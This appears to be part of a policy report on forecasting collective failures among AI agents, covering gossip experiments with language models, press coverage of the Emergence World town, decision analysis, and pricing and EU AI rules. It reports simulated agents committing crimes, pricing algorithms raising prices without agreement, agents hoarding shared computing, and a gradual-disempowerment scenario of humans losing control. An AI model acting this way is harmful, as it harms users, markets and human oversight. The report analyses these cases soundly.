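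Agents like these don't react to one another, so a model built from them might forecast an ordinary month well but would miss a collective failure completely. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses a model by its track record, because most months are ordinary, and a model that leaves out the dangerous interaction can have the best score until a collective failure happens.

### Predicting what a simulation will do

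Edmonds allows for one restricted kind of prediction, in which modellers predict the behaviour of their own simulations to understand them. Wu and Xiao (2026) attempt this for populations of AI agents in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*. Before running the test, they write down whether they expect something that keeps a small group cooperative, such as gossip about cheats, to still work in a large one.

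Gossip can change a decision only if it reaches the agent who is deciding and that agent cares about it. Wu and Xiao therefore split the effect into exposure and response:

E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

E(N) is the mechanism's effect in a population of N agents, compared with the same population without the mechanism. Each j is a route by which information can reach a decision. The exposure qⱼ is the share of decisions that information reaches by route j, and the response Δⱼ is how much that information changes behaviour when it reaches a decision. The last term covers routes that affect one another.

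In one of their hand-programmed societies, for example, agents repeatedly decide whether to give something to a partner, and on average they give with probability 0.65. An agent that has heard its partner refused to give in the past cuts its own probability to a fifth of its usual value, or 0.13 on average. The response is therefore about −0.52, which anyone can work out from the rules without running the program.

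Each agent that is refused tells four others at random. In a group of ten, the news reaches most of the decisions where it matters, but in a group of a thousand it reaches almost none.

| How agents learn of refusals | Exposure | Exposure × −0.52 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip among 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Gossip among 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | about 0.93 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

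The agents follow the same rule in all three rows. Gossip fails in the large group only because it seldom reaches anyone who is about to deal with the cheat, and a public record solves the problem.

### How large a group can gossip protect?

Wu and Xiao also derive the size at which gossip stops working. Suppose each agent refuses to give in a share k of rounds, each victim tells f others, and each report lasts τ rounds before the listener forgets it. The average agent then holds about k × f × τ reports at any time, spread over N − 1 possible partners. The chance of holding a report about the current partner is therefore about:

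q ≈ k × f × τ / (N − 1)

With k = 0.2, f = 4 and τ = 10, each agent holds about eight reports, which cover 40% of its partners in a group of 21 and 1% in a group of 801. Doubling either f, the number of agents each report reaches, or τ, the time agents remember it, lets gossip protect a group about twice as large at the same coverage.

To test this, Wu and Xiao measured how the failure point changed with f × τ. An exponent of 1 would mean that the two are proportional. The fitted exponent was 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Two populations with the same product failed at the same size, about 63. Reports reached six agents for ten rounds in one population and three agents for twenty rounds in the other.

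This was Wu and Xiao's second attempt. In the first, each agent could hold only 20 reports, and the exponent was 0.245, which failed the test they had set in advance. They then removed the memory limit and changed how they defined the failure point, so it's unclear which change was responsible for the success.

A plausible explanation is that new reports push out old ones. If reports arrive at rate λ and memory holds M of them, a report's effective lifetime is roughly 1 / (1/τ + λ/M). With τ = 10, M = 20 and two reports arriving per round, a report lasts about five rounds instead of ten. Doubling the reach doubles the arrivals and cuts the lifetime to about 3.3 rounds, so the protected population grows by only a third.

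The failed version may be more relevant to deployed agents, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The simple law nearly follows from the assumptions, so its success mainly confirms that the algebra is right for agents that never run out of memory.

### What language models do with a report

Code doesn't show how a language model will respond, so Wu and Xiao measured its responses one decision at a time. After reading a short note, the model could keep a credit or give it up so that its partner received three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave every time when it knew nothing about its partner, but never when the note said that this partner had kept a credit in an earlier round. The same note about somebody else made no difference.

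Five of the six configurations tested responded in this direction, though Claude Opus 4.8 still gave half the time. The exception was DeepSeek's model with reasoning switched off, which gave every time despite the note. The same model never gave with reasoning switched on, so a single setting can determine whether gossip has any effect.

The wording also changed how punishment would depend on group size. Claude Sonnet 5 was told that 25 participants had reported its partner, and only some versions added what percentage of the whole group this was.

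| Stated size of the group | Gave after reading a count | Gave after reading a count and percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 0% |
| 200 | 71% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 100% |

The two versions also differed in tone, so comparing them with each other is unsafe, but each column used the same wording throughout, so group sizes can be compared within it. When the message used a count, group size had no detectable effect. When it used a percentage, the model refused to give if 62.5% of the group had complained and almost always gave if 12.5% had. A developer who adds a percentage to a warning message could therefore weaken it in large groups and not notice in a small trial.

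Wu and Xiao then combined the parts in a small society with one scripted cheat. Gossip triggered ten punishments among 8 agents, but with 64 agents it reached none of 945 decisions. Outside the final round, the measured parts added up exactly to the total effect.

When Wu and Xiao had language models play complete donation games, nearly all of the models donated in every round except the last, and changing the payoffs made no difference across twelve versions of the prompt. This is a problem for larger claims about societies of language models, because gossip about cheats has no effect if nobody cheats.

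### Successes and failures on new ground

The method did well on code that other people had written. Wu and Xiao used a public library of strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted that one cooperative strategy would lose its advantage between 20 and 40 players. Each player had a fixed number of turns, so with more opponents it met each one less often and had less chance to reward cooperation. All twenty numbers they filed matched the results exactly. But the program involved no chance, so this tested their understanding of the code rather than their ability to forecast something uncertain.

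They also applied the method to published models without looking at the results. For a model with limited memory, they predicted the right shape of decline but placed the turning point too early by a factor of two to two and a half. For a grid of language-model agents, they declined to predict the overall outcome because they hadn't yet measured how strongly neighbours influenced one another. This was sensible, but a method that often gives no prediction can't replace a forecast. They excluded another case because the AI system doing the analysis recognised the research behind it.

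The hardest test used two language models and a warning that included a percentage. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, Wu and Xiao predicted giving rates of 0.40 when the stated group size was 40 and 0.68 when it was 200, each with a margin of 0.20 either way. The observed rates, 0.50 and 0.71, fell within those margins, but this is a modest success because each predicted band covers two-fifths of the possible range. For Claude Sonnet 5, they predicted that the stated size would hardly matter. That prediction failed all four of its criteria because small percentages did not affect the model's giving, while large ones changed it sharply.

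Altogether they list twelve results that failed, were inconclusive or showed that their criteria were inadequate. One concerned their prediction that human reviewers for a large machine-learning conference would leave more reviews until the deadline in research areas under more pressure. But in all 21 areas, between 57% and 63% of the on-time reviews arrived in the last three days.

Such a complete list of failures is rare in this field and makes the successes easier to believe. The main weakness is that Wu and Xiao kept the record of predictions themselves, without registering it independently. Almost all their predictions are also about simulated societies. They support statements like "private warnings will stop working in this marketplace when it grows from ten agents to a thousand", as long as the marketplace works like the model. They give no estimate of how likely a deployed marketplace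 is to fail.

### The same name, a different model

Wu and Xiao found that one model's behaviour changed while they were studying it. When it had no information about its partner, it gave about 60% of the time at first. Within days, the rate under the same model name was 93%.

The change matters because the response is the difference between two rates. If a bad report always stops the model from giving, the response is −0.60 at first and −0.93 a few days later. For a report that reaches half of all decisions, the predicted effect grows from −0.30 to −0.47 with the same prompt and code.

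Across versions of the model, the direction of the effects was more stable than their size. A report about the partner consistently reduced giving, and a report about someone else consistently had no effect. There were exceptions, such as a strong response to percentages that appeared in one version but not in another. Forecasts depend on both size and direction, so model updates tend to undermine them sooner than they undermine claims about mechanisms, which depend mostly on direction.

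### Are AI populations easier to forecast than human ones?

AI collectives are in one respect much easier to forecast than economies, because an operator can copy and rerun them, whereas economists can't rerun the Austrian economy. Wu and Xiao's study took roughly 6,600 calls to language models. Copying lets an operator easily estimate p(s) in the formula for P(failure) for any setting the operator can reproduce.

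The weights are harder to determine. A company may know its own prompts and tools, but if its agents trade with other companies' agents, it usually doesn't know which models those agents run on, what instructions they have or how many there will be.

Models are also replaced much faster than people change their habits. Wu and Xiao ran their first tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July 2026 and used Claude Sonnet 5 as their main model from the next day. A forecast a year ahead depends on how models that don't exist yet will behave, and data on today's models may be of little help in predicting that. The advantage of copying therefore shrinks for longer forecasts. A one-week forecast for a closed population running a fixed version of one model could well be better than anything economists can produce. Forecasters probably have less evidence for predicting an open market of AI agents next year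 than for predicting Austria's GDP.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. In Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, a mathematician predicts the future of a civilisation. Daily Philosophy's *Asimov's Psychohistory* points out that his predictions would have to stay secret so that people didn't interfere. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London used a simulation of individual people to estimate that about 510,000 would die of covid in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. Britain locked down a week later, so people's behaviour did change and nobody could check the estimate.

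Suppose a computing pool has a 40% chance of running low if nobody reacts. Its operator takes more precautions the higher the published forecast r, so the real risk becomes 0.4 × (1 − r). Publishing 40% lowers the risk to 24%, which makes the forecast wrong. The only forecast that comes true on average is about 28.6%, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.286) is also about 0.286. To find it, the forecaster has to know how the operator will react.

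AI agents' reactions to a forecast may instead help cause the failure it predicts. Agents with web access could read that the pool is likely to run low and book extra time before it does, as a person might empty a supermarket shelf after hearing about a shortage.

Useful warnings can also get bad scores. If the operator reads a 40% forecast of failure, adds capacity and prevents the failure, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a rival forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0. The forecaster could avoid this by giving one probability for the case where the operator adds capacity and another for the case where it doesn't, but only one of the two could be scored. An operator with many separate pools could run a fair test by showing the forecasts to a random half of its managers and scoring the forecasts on the other half's pools, but few operators would leave half of their pools without a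 warning if the failure were serious.

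## What weight each kind of result deserves in policy

Officials usually have to act before they can get a forecast with a track record, and they may be tempted to treat a model's output as that forecast. Canada's fisheries department did something like this with cod in the 1980s. *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) presents the case as a warning to people who build simulations for governments.

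### Twice as many cod on paper

The department used mathematical models to estimate how many cod lived off Newfoundland and Labrador and how many the boats could catch. The models showed a growing stock, so investment in the fishery continued through much of the decade. Inshore fishermen kept saying the cod were in trouble. Several commissions investigated, but they relied on the same kind of model-based assessment and failed to see how bad things were.

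In 1989 the department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the cod stock by up to a factor of two. On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister halted all cod fishing off that coast, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day.

An error of that size would empty the fixed-catch lake within a month. If the lake holds 50 tons and officials believe it holds 100, they will allow a catch of 50.

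The cod models were not agent-based, and researchers have also blamed overfishing, environmental conditions and poor management for the collapse. But an independent review, the Harris report, harshly criticised the estimates, finding that the scientists had been overconfident in their predictions and had relied on short, unreliable data series. Edmonds and ní Aodha add that formal models can lead people to disregard other evidence, which in this case included what the fishermen saw from their boats.

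They expect agent-based models to make this problem worse in some ways. Such models look more like the real thing, so people more easily forget that they are models. The models also contain so many assumptions that nobody can easily tell when a new use violates one. And people further from the work may trust it more than those who did it.

### Listing what could go wrong

Governments often plan a policy by setting measurable goals, describing the options, predicting the costs and benefits of each, and picking the best. Edmonds and ní Aodha point out that this fails if nobody can make the predictions. They think agent-based models usually can't make them, because too many of the assumptions about how agents decide are unreliable, modellers have no general theory for choosing which mechanisms to include, and some systems are too unpredictable however much anyone knows about them.

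One proposal is to use simulations to find some of the ways a policy could go wrong, without assigning a probability to any of them. Officials can then prepare for outcomes they would not otherwise have thought of.

Their example is a simulated sea in which plants, plant-eating fish and predators evolve together. They saved one mature ecosystem and restarted it 20 times at each level of fishing, with a different random seed each time. Over 1,000 time steps, the average catch was highest when boats tried to take 50 fish per step. But at every level above 30, at least one of the 20 runs ended with no fish of any species. A manager who looked only at the average catch would have chosen 50 and missed the extinctions.

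The individual runs suggest why this happens. Fish numbers swing chaotically even when nobody fishes. Fishing creates a danger zone at the low end of these swings, and heavier fishing widens it. Sooner or later the numbers fall into it. The fishing method can matter too. At 40 fish per step, clearing one patch of sea at a time affected the number of species differently from spreading the same catch evenly, while at 20 the two methods had similar effects.

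Edmonds and ní Aodha don't know whether any real sea behaves like this. Even so, their model suggests some useful questions for a fisheries manager: whether the stock swings widely by itself, whether it is near a low point now, and where the boats are fishing.

The simulation can also help researchers design early-warning indicators. They look for what changes shortly before a simulated collapse, then measure the same thing in the real system. In a shared computing pool, for example, the sign might be a rise in bookings by agents that have no task waiting. This is a much more modest use of early data than predicting a society's fate from its first week, because the operator only needs to know what to watch.

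### Policies that do tolerably in many futures

Policymakers can't decide what to do from a list of possible failures, and such a list can grow without limit. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguishes models that combine existing knowledge into a tool for prediction from exploratory models, which help people reason about systems that remain very uncertain. He warns that people often confuse the two, although they need different methods. Bankes (1998), in *Policy analysis for complex and uncertain systems through computational experiments*, considers accurate prediction of the details "essentially impossible" for systems of many interacting, adaptive agents, and a market of AI agents is such a system.

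*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* combines exploratory modelling with the robust decision methods developed by Robert Lempert and others. These methods look for a policy that works tolerably well across many possible futures, including ones whose probability nobody knows, whereas conventional decision analysis needs agreed probabilities at the start.

Suppose the operator of a computing pool is considering three options. The table gives each option's total cost in three possible futures, in millions of dollars. Regret is how much more an option costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

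| Option | Agents rarely hoard | Identical agents hoard | Demand doubles | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 30 | 44 |
| Cap each agent's bookings | 1 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Double the capacity | 20 | 30 | 20 | 24 |

The cap is the best option in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than $6 million worse than the best. An operator with no idea which future is coming could reasonably choose it. Before adopting the cap, she could look for a future in which it fails, perhaps because companies open extra accounts to get around it, and improve the rule.

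This method still depends partly on judgments of probability, because someone has to decide which futures are credible enough to include. For example, the operator could add a fourth future in which the cap delays an urgent job and costs $60 million, doubling the capacity still costs $20 million, and doing nothing costs nothing. Doubling the capacity would then have the smallest maximum regret, at $24 million. The recommendation would change however unlikely the fourth future was.

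It often helps to ask how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. If only the first two futures were possible, the cap would save $44 million in the one with hoarding and cost $1 million more than doing nothing in the other. It would be worth having if the chance of hoarding were above 1 in 45, or about 2%. The operator then needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below 2%, which is much easier than forecasting it precisely.

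### How far one simulation should move a decision

Suppose a measure costs $2 million and would prevent a collective failure that causes $200 million of damage. If the decision-maker cares only about expected costs, the measure is worth buying when the chance of failure is above 1%.

She thinks there is a 10% chance that the mechanism she fears operates among real agents. If it does, she puts the chance of a failure at 5%, and if it doesn't, at zero. The overall chance of a failure is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, so she should not buy the measure.

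Then a team simulates the agents and the failure appears. How much this should change her mind depends on how much likelier the result was if the mechanism is real than if it isn't. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% belief means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 3 changes them to 3 to 9, or 25%. The chance of failure rises to 25% × 5% = 1.25%, so she should buy the measure.

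| Evidence | Belief that the mechanism is real | Chance of failure | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 10% | 0.5% | $1 million |
| Failure appears, ratio 3 | 25% | 1.25% | $2.5 million |
| Failure appears, ratio 1.1 | 10.9% | 0.54% | $1.1 million |

A simulation that uses the deployed model and instructions might show the failure 60% of the time if the mechanism is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A team that keeps adjusting the prompts until something goes wrong might find a failure 99% of the time if the mechanism is real and 90% of the time if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 1.1. Both could produce the same dramatic transcript, and either transcript would be a valid possibility proof, but only the first result should affect the decision.

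The decision-maker can use the same numbers to work out what each simulation is worth before anyone runs it. The careful team has a 24% chance of finding the failure (10% × 60% plus 90% × 20%). If it does, buying the measure yields an expected net gain of $0.5 million. She should therefore pay up to $120,000 (24% × $0.5 million) for the careful simulation. She should pay nothing for the other one, because neither of its possible results would lead her to buy the measure.

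Weak results can add up. Ten results with a ratio of 1.1 each would raise her belief to about 22% and the chance of failure to 1.1%, which is just enough. But this works only if the results are independent, and ten papers that test the same language model in the same simulated fishery are not independent.

Her decision to act on the 1.25% is also fragile. The simulation gave her some evidence about whether the mechanism is real, but none about the 5% chance that a real mechanism would cause a failure. If she is 25% confident that the mechanism is real, the measure pays only if that chance is above 4%. If it is actually 2%, she has wasted her money. The calculation also assumes that the measure prevents all the damage. If it prevented only half, it would pay only if the overall chance of failure were above 2%.

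### Cheap measures first

Even if a perfect possibility proof convinced her that the mechanism operates among real agents, the chance of failure would still be only 5%. Further proof that the mechanism exists could not justify a measure that is worthwhile only if that chance is higher.

| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the agents together and monitor them | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
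| Limit what each agent can book | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Rebuild the system so that agents share nothing | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |

Testing and monitoring were already worth paying for at 0.5%, the estimate before anyone ran a simulation. A possibility proof helps here mainly by showing testers what to look for. The limit on bookings is the one decision that a good simulation can settle. Justifying a rebuild of the system requires a different kind of evidence, such as records from deployed agents or forecasts from a method that has been right before.

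A rule that an operator can drop next month also needs less evidence than one that will last for years. If the rule is a mistake, dropping it early avoids most of the harm, and the operator still learns something from trying it. But temporary rules can be hard to remove, because firms build their systems around them and some firms profit from them. Even minor checks do harm if they delay thousands of ordinary transactions.

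Much official advice recommends measures that are easy to adopt. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* recommends that organisations evaluate interacting agents together as a system, and limit what an agent can access if it deals with anonymous outsiders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes Gradient Institute's approach as progressive testing, which starts with controlled simulations and moves on to monitored pilots. This order is sensible because each stage supplies evidence that the previous one could not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions Anthropic's limits on how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work to one another, which an engineer can change in an afternoon.

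These steps work best when one organisation runs all the agents. Gradient Institute warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* concludes that failures which compound across many deployments need measures that no party can take alone. Companies would have to agree on common rules, or a government would have to impose them. Both are slower and harder to undo than these steps, so they need better evidence. That evidence is also the hardest to get, because no company can reproduce an open market full of other companies' agents.

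### A town in the headlines

One objection to giving possibility proofs any weight is that people will mistake them for predictions. The simulated town in Emergence World is a good test of this objection because the press covered it enthusiastically.

The headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* asks whether the agents would do the same in the real world, which is the right question. The article reports that the town's makers call it the best way to work out how AI "can behave in the real world". "Can" is a claim about possibility, but a hurried reader may take it to mean "will". According to the summary line of *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), some models made stable homes while others "burned it all to the ground".

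Chinese coverage was similar. A section heading in DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* ("What happens when AI governs a city for 15 days?", 2026) describes a move from testing whether AI works to observing what will happen. *AI社会实验* (2026), from the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that such experiments come closer than benchmark scores to the problems AI will really face. It also suggests that a future world of millions of interacting AIs may exceed human control, which is a large extrapolation from ten agents in a town.

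Every agent died in two of the five simulated towns. An official who mistook this result for a forecast might put the risk at 40% and, with $200 million at stake, pay up to $80 million for protection.

She might also choose the wrong safeguards. The headlines are about crime, but the GPT-5-mini agents died because they ran out of energy. The Grok agents committed all 183 of their crimes in about four days, which seems to conflict with the researchers' explanation, reported by Live Science, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

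The objection is a good argument against careless reporting but a weaker one against publishing demonstrations. People cannot prepare for a failure they have never imagined, and a memorable story reaches officials who will never read a technical paper. Edmonds and ní Aodha ask modellers not to oversell their models and to make sure caveats accompany the conclusions. Headlines rarely include a caveat from the last paragraph, so it is safer to state the condition in the finding itself. "Ten agents died because they did not keep buying energy" is nearly as interesting as "AI society collapses" and harder to misread.

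### Waiting has a price too

The opposite objection is that demanding forecasts will make governments act too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policies based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

How serious this is depends on whether the problem gets harder to fix. Suppose the $2 million measure doubles in price every year because companies come to depend on the agents it would restrict. Building a record of scored forecasts takes five years, and by then the measure costs $64 million and is worth its price only if the chance of failure is above 32%. A lower risk that would have justified action at the start no longer does, even if the forecasts confirm it. If the price stays at $2 million, waiting risks only the damage that might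 occur in those five years.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the most important risk may get steadily harder to fix. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

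States that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent, since a government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them. The effects can also spread between institutions. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more of them, while the people who object have less money and bargaining power than before. Each firm and government only has to follow its own incentives for this to happen, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity and might even lead to extinction.

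The argument describes what this report would call a collective failure on the largest scale. Waiting for proof would be especially dangerous because as people lose influence, they also lose the ability to reverse that loss. Some specialists have similar worries about agents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expects people to lose track of a complex system of millions of autonomous agents. Another sees interactions between agents more as a factor that worsens other risks than as a separate risk.

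The paper by Kulveit and colleagues is a possibility argument in words, with no simulation and no probability estimate of its own. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises it and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička thinks people would notice, organise and fight back, and that the resulting conflict could slow the trend, reverse it or change its direction unexpectedly. He therefore considers the scenarios unlikely to unfold as described.

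Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in any forecast, and that leaving it out makes a smooth decline look more certain than it is. But he overstates how far Kulveit and colleagues ignore it. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether institutions could keep one another in check, and they give reasons why both might fail. They and Jedlička disagree about whether resistance would be strong enough and come early enough. Neither side has measured that, and Jedlička's historical examples, which he offers mainly as illustrations, can't settle it.

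The threshold method leads to strange conclusions here. If the loss is $200 trillion, a $2 million measure is worth its cost at any probability above one in a hundred million, so almost any story about a catastrophe would justify almost any precaution. But precautions could also have catastrophic side effects. Kulveit and colleagues describe one example. If the state taxes AI companies and distributes the money, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. When both acting and not acting could lead to disaster, the size of the loss isn't enough to decide whether to act, and there has to be evidence that one disaster is more likely than the other.

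Governments have good reason to begin with measurement, which is inexpensive and unlikely to cause a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much popular culture people still create, along with early-warning indicators for feedback between institutions. They also suggest stronger steps, such as mandatory human oversight and limits on AI systems owning assets, but expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may pull ahead. The forecast needed to justify a costly limit does not yet exist, but a government could shorten the wait by collecting these figures now and deciding in advance what change in them would justify one.

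### Pricing laws stop short of the simulated sellers

California has already legislated on pricing algorithms with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic pricing under fire* explains that the law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing another party into adopting the price the algorithm recommends, and is meant to make it easier for some conspiracy claims to get past their first hearing in court.

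Other places have concentrated on housing. Connecticut has banned algorithmic rent-setting, and Squire Patton Boggs' *State legislation increasingly targets pricing technologies* describes a New York statute on rent-setting software, as well as bans in San Diego, San Francisco and Philadelphia. New York also has a disclosure law for algorithmic pricing, which carries penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

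The Q-learning simulations concern a different danger, because the simulated sellers had no agreement and nobody coerced them. California's law appears not to cover such sellers, although courts have yet to settle its limits. A PYMNTS summary suggests that the law may largely match existing enforcement, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted* reports that courts disagree about which legal test to apply, but that evidence on whether an algorithm used competitors' information has been important in the cases so far.

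Lawmakers have mostly dealt with shared software, where there are real products and lawsuits, and left independent learning alone. They are probably right not to ban learning algorithms outright on the basis of the simulations, because a ban would be costly, many such programs do no harm, and researchers still disagree about why the simulated prices rose.

Doing nothing is harder to defend, because field evidence from German petrol stations also shows higher margins. One inexpensive response would be to give competition authorities access to firms' pricing software, so they could run the tests with forced price cuts and rises themselves.

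### Scenarios and estimates in the EU code

The European Union has gone further in writing risk modelling into official practice. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules.

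Companies that sign the code commit to identifying systemic risks and developing scenarios for each one. They then gather information, evaluate the AI model, and model and estimate the risk, while monitoring what happens after release. Separating scenarios from estimates is useful because a simulated collapse can suggest a scenario and a test without determining the estimate. Companies should not use the share of runs that collapsed directly in the risk estimate, because it depends on settings the researchers chose.

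The code also calls for forecasts in one place. A signatory that sorts risks into tiers has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties. People could later check such an estimate against what happened, which they can't do with a scenario.

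The code invokes the precautionary principle for uncertain risks. If scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, signatories should consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. In the $200 million example, this puts a poorly understood failure on the list to investigate but doesn't supply the missing 5% figure.

The code is not well suited to collective failure because it applies to model providers and not to the systems that others build with their models. Under the code, signatories should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and cooperate with other companies in the supply chain. But a provider may not know how many of its customers' agents will share one warehouse, or what instructions they will have. The customers, who do not sign the code, know more about this.

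### A simulated fishery among documented failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how easily even a careful document can confuse what a simulation proves possible with what it forecasts. It warns that errors can spread between agents, and that agents built on the same model may fail at the same time. It then states, accurately, that "empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited".

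The same chapter has a table of documented reliability problems. Some entries describe real incidents, such as legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and passengers who read about a bereavement discount that did not exist. The entry for multi-agent systems, a failure to manage shared resources, comes from the fishery simulation by Piatti and colleagues, in which the agents emptied their lake. Someone who reads only the table could easily conclude that deployed agents have already exhausted a shared resource.

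According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so officials have to decide for themselves what each entry justifies. An extra column stating whether each failure occurred in a simulation, a controlled trial or ordinary use would make that much easier. Officials could then use the fishery simulation to decide what to test, and the incidents to get an idea of what is already going wrong.
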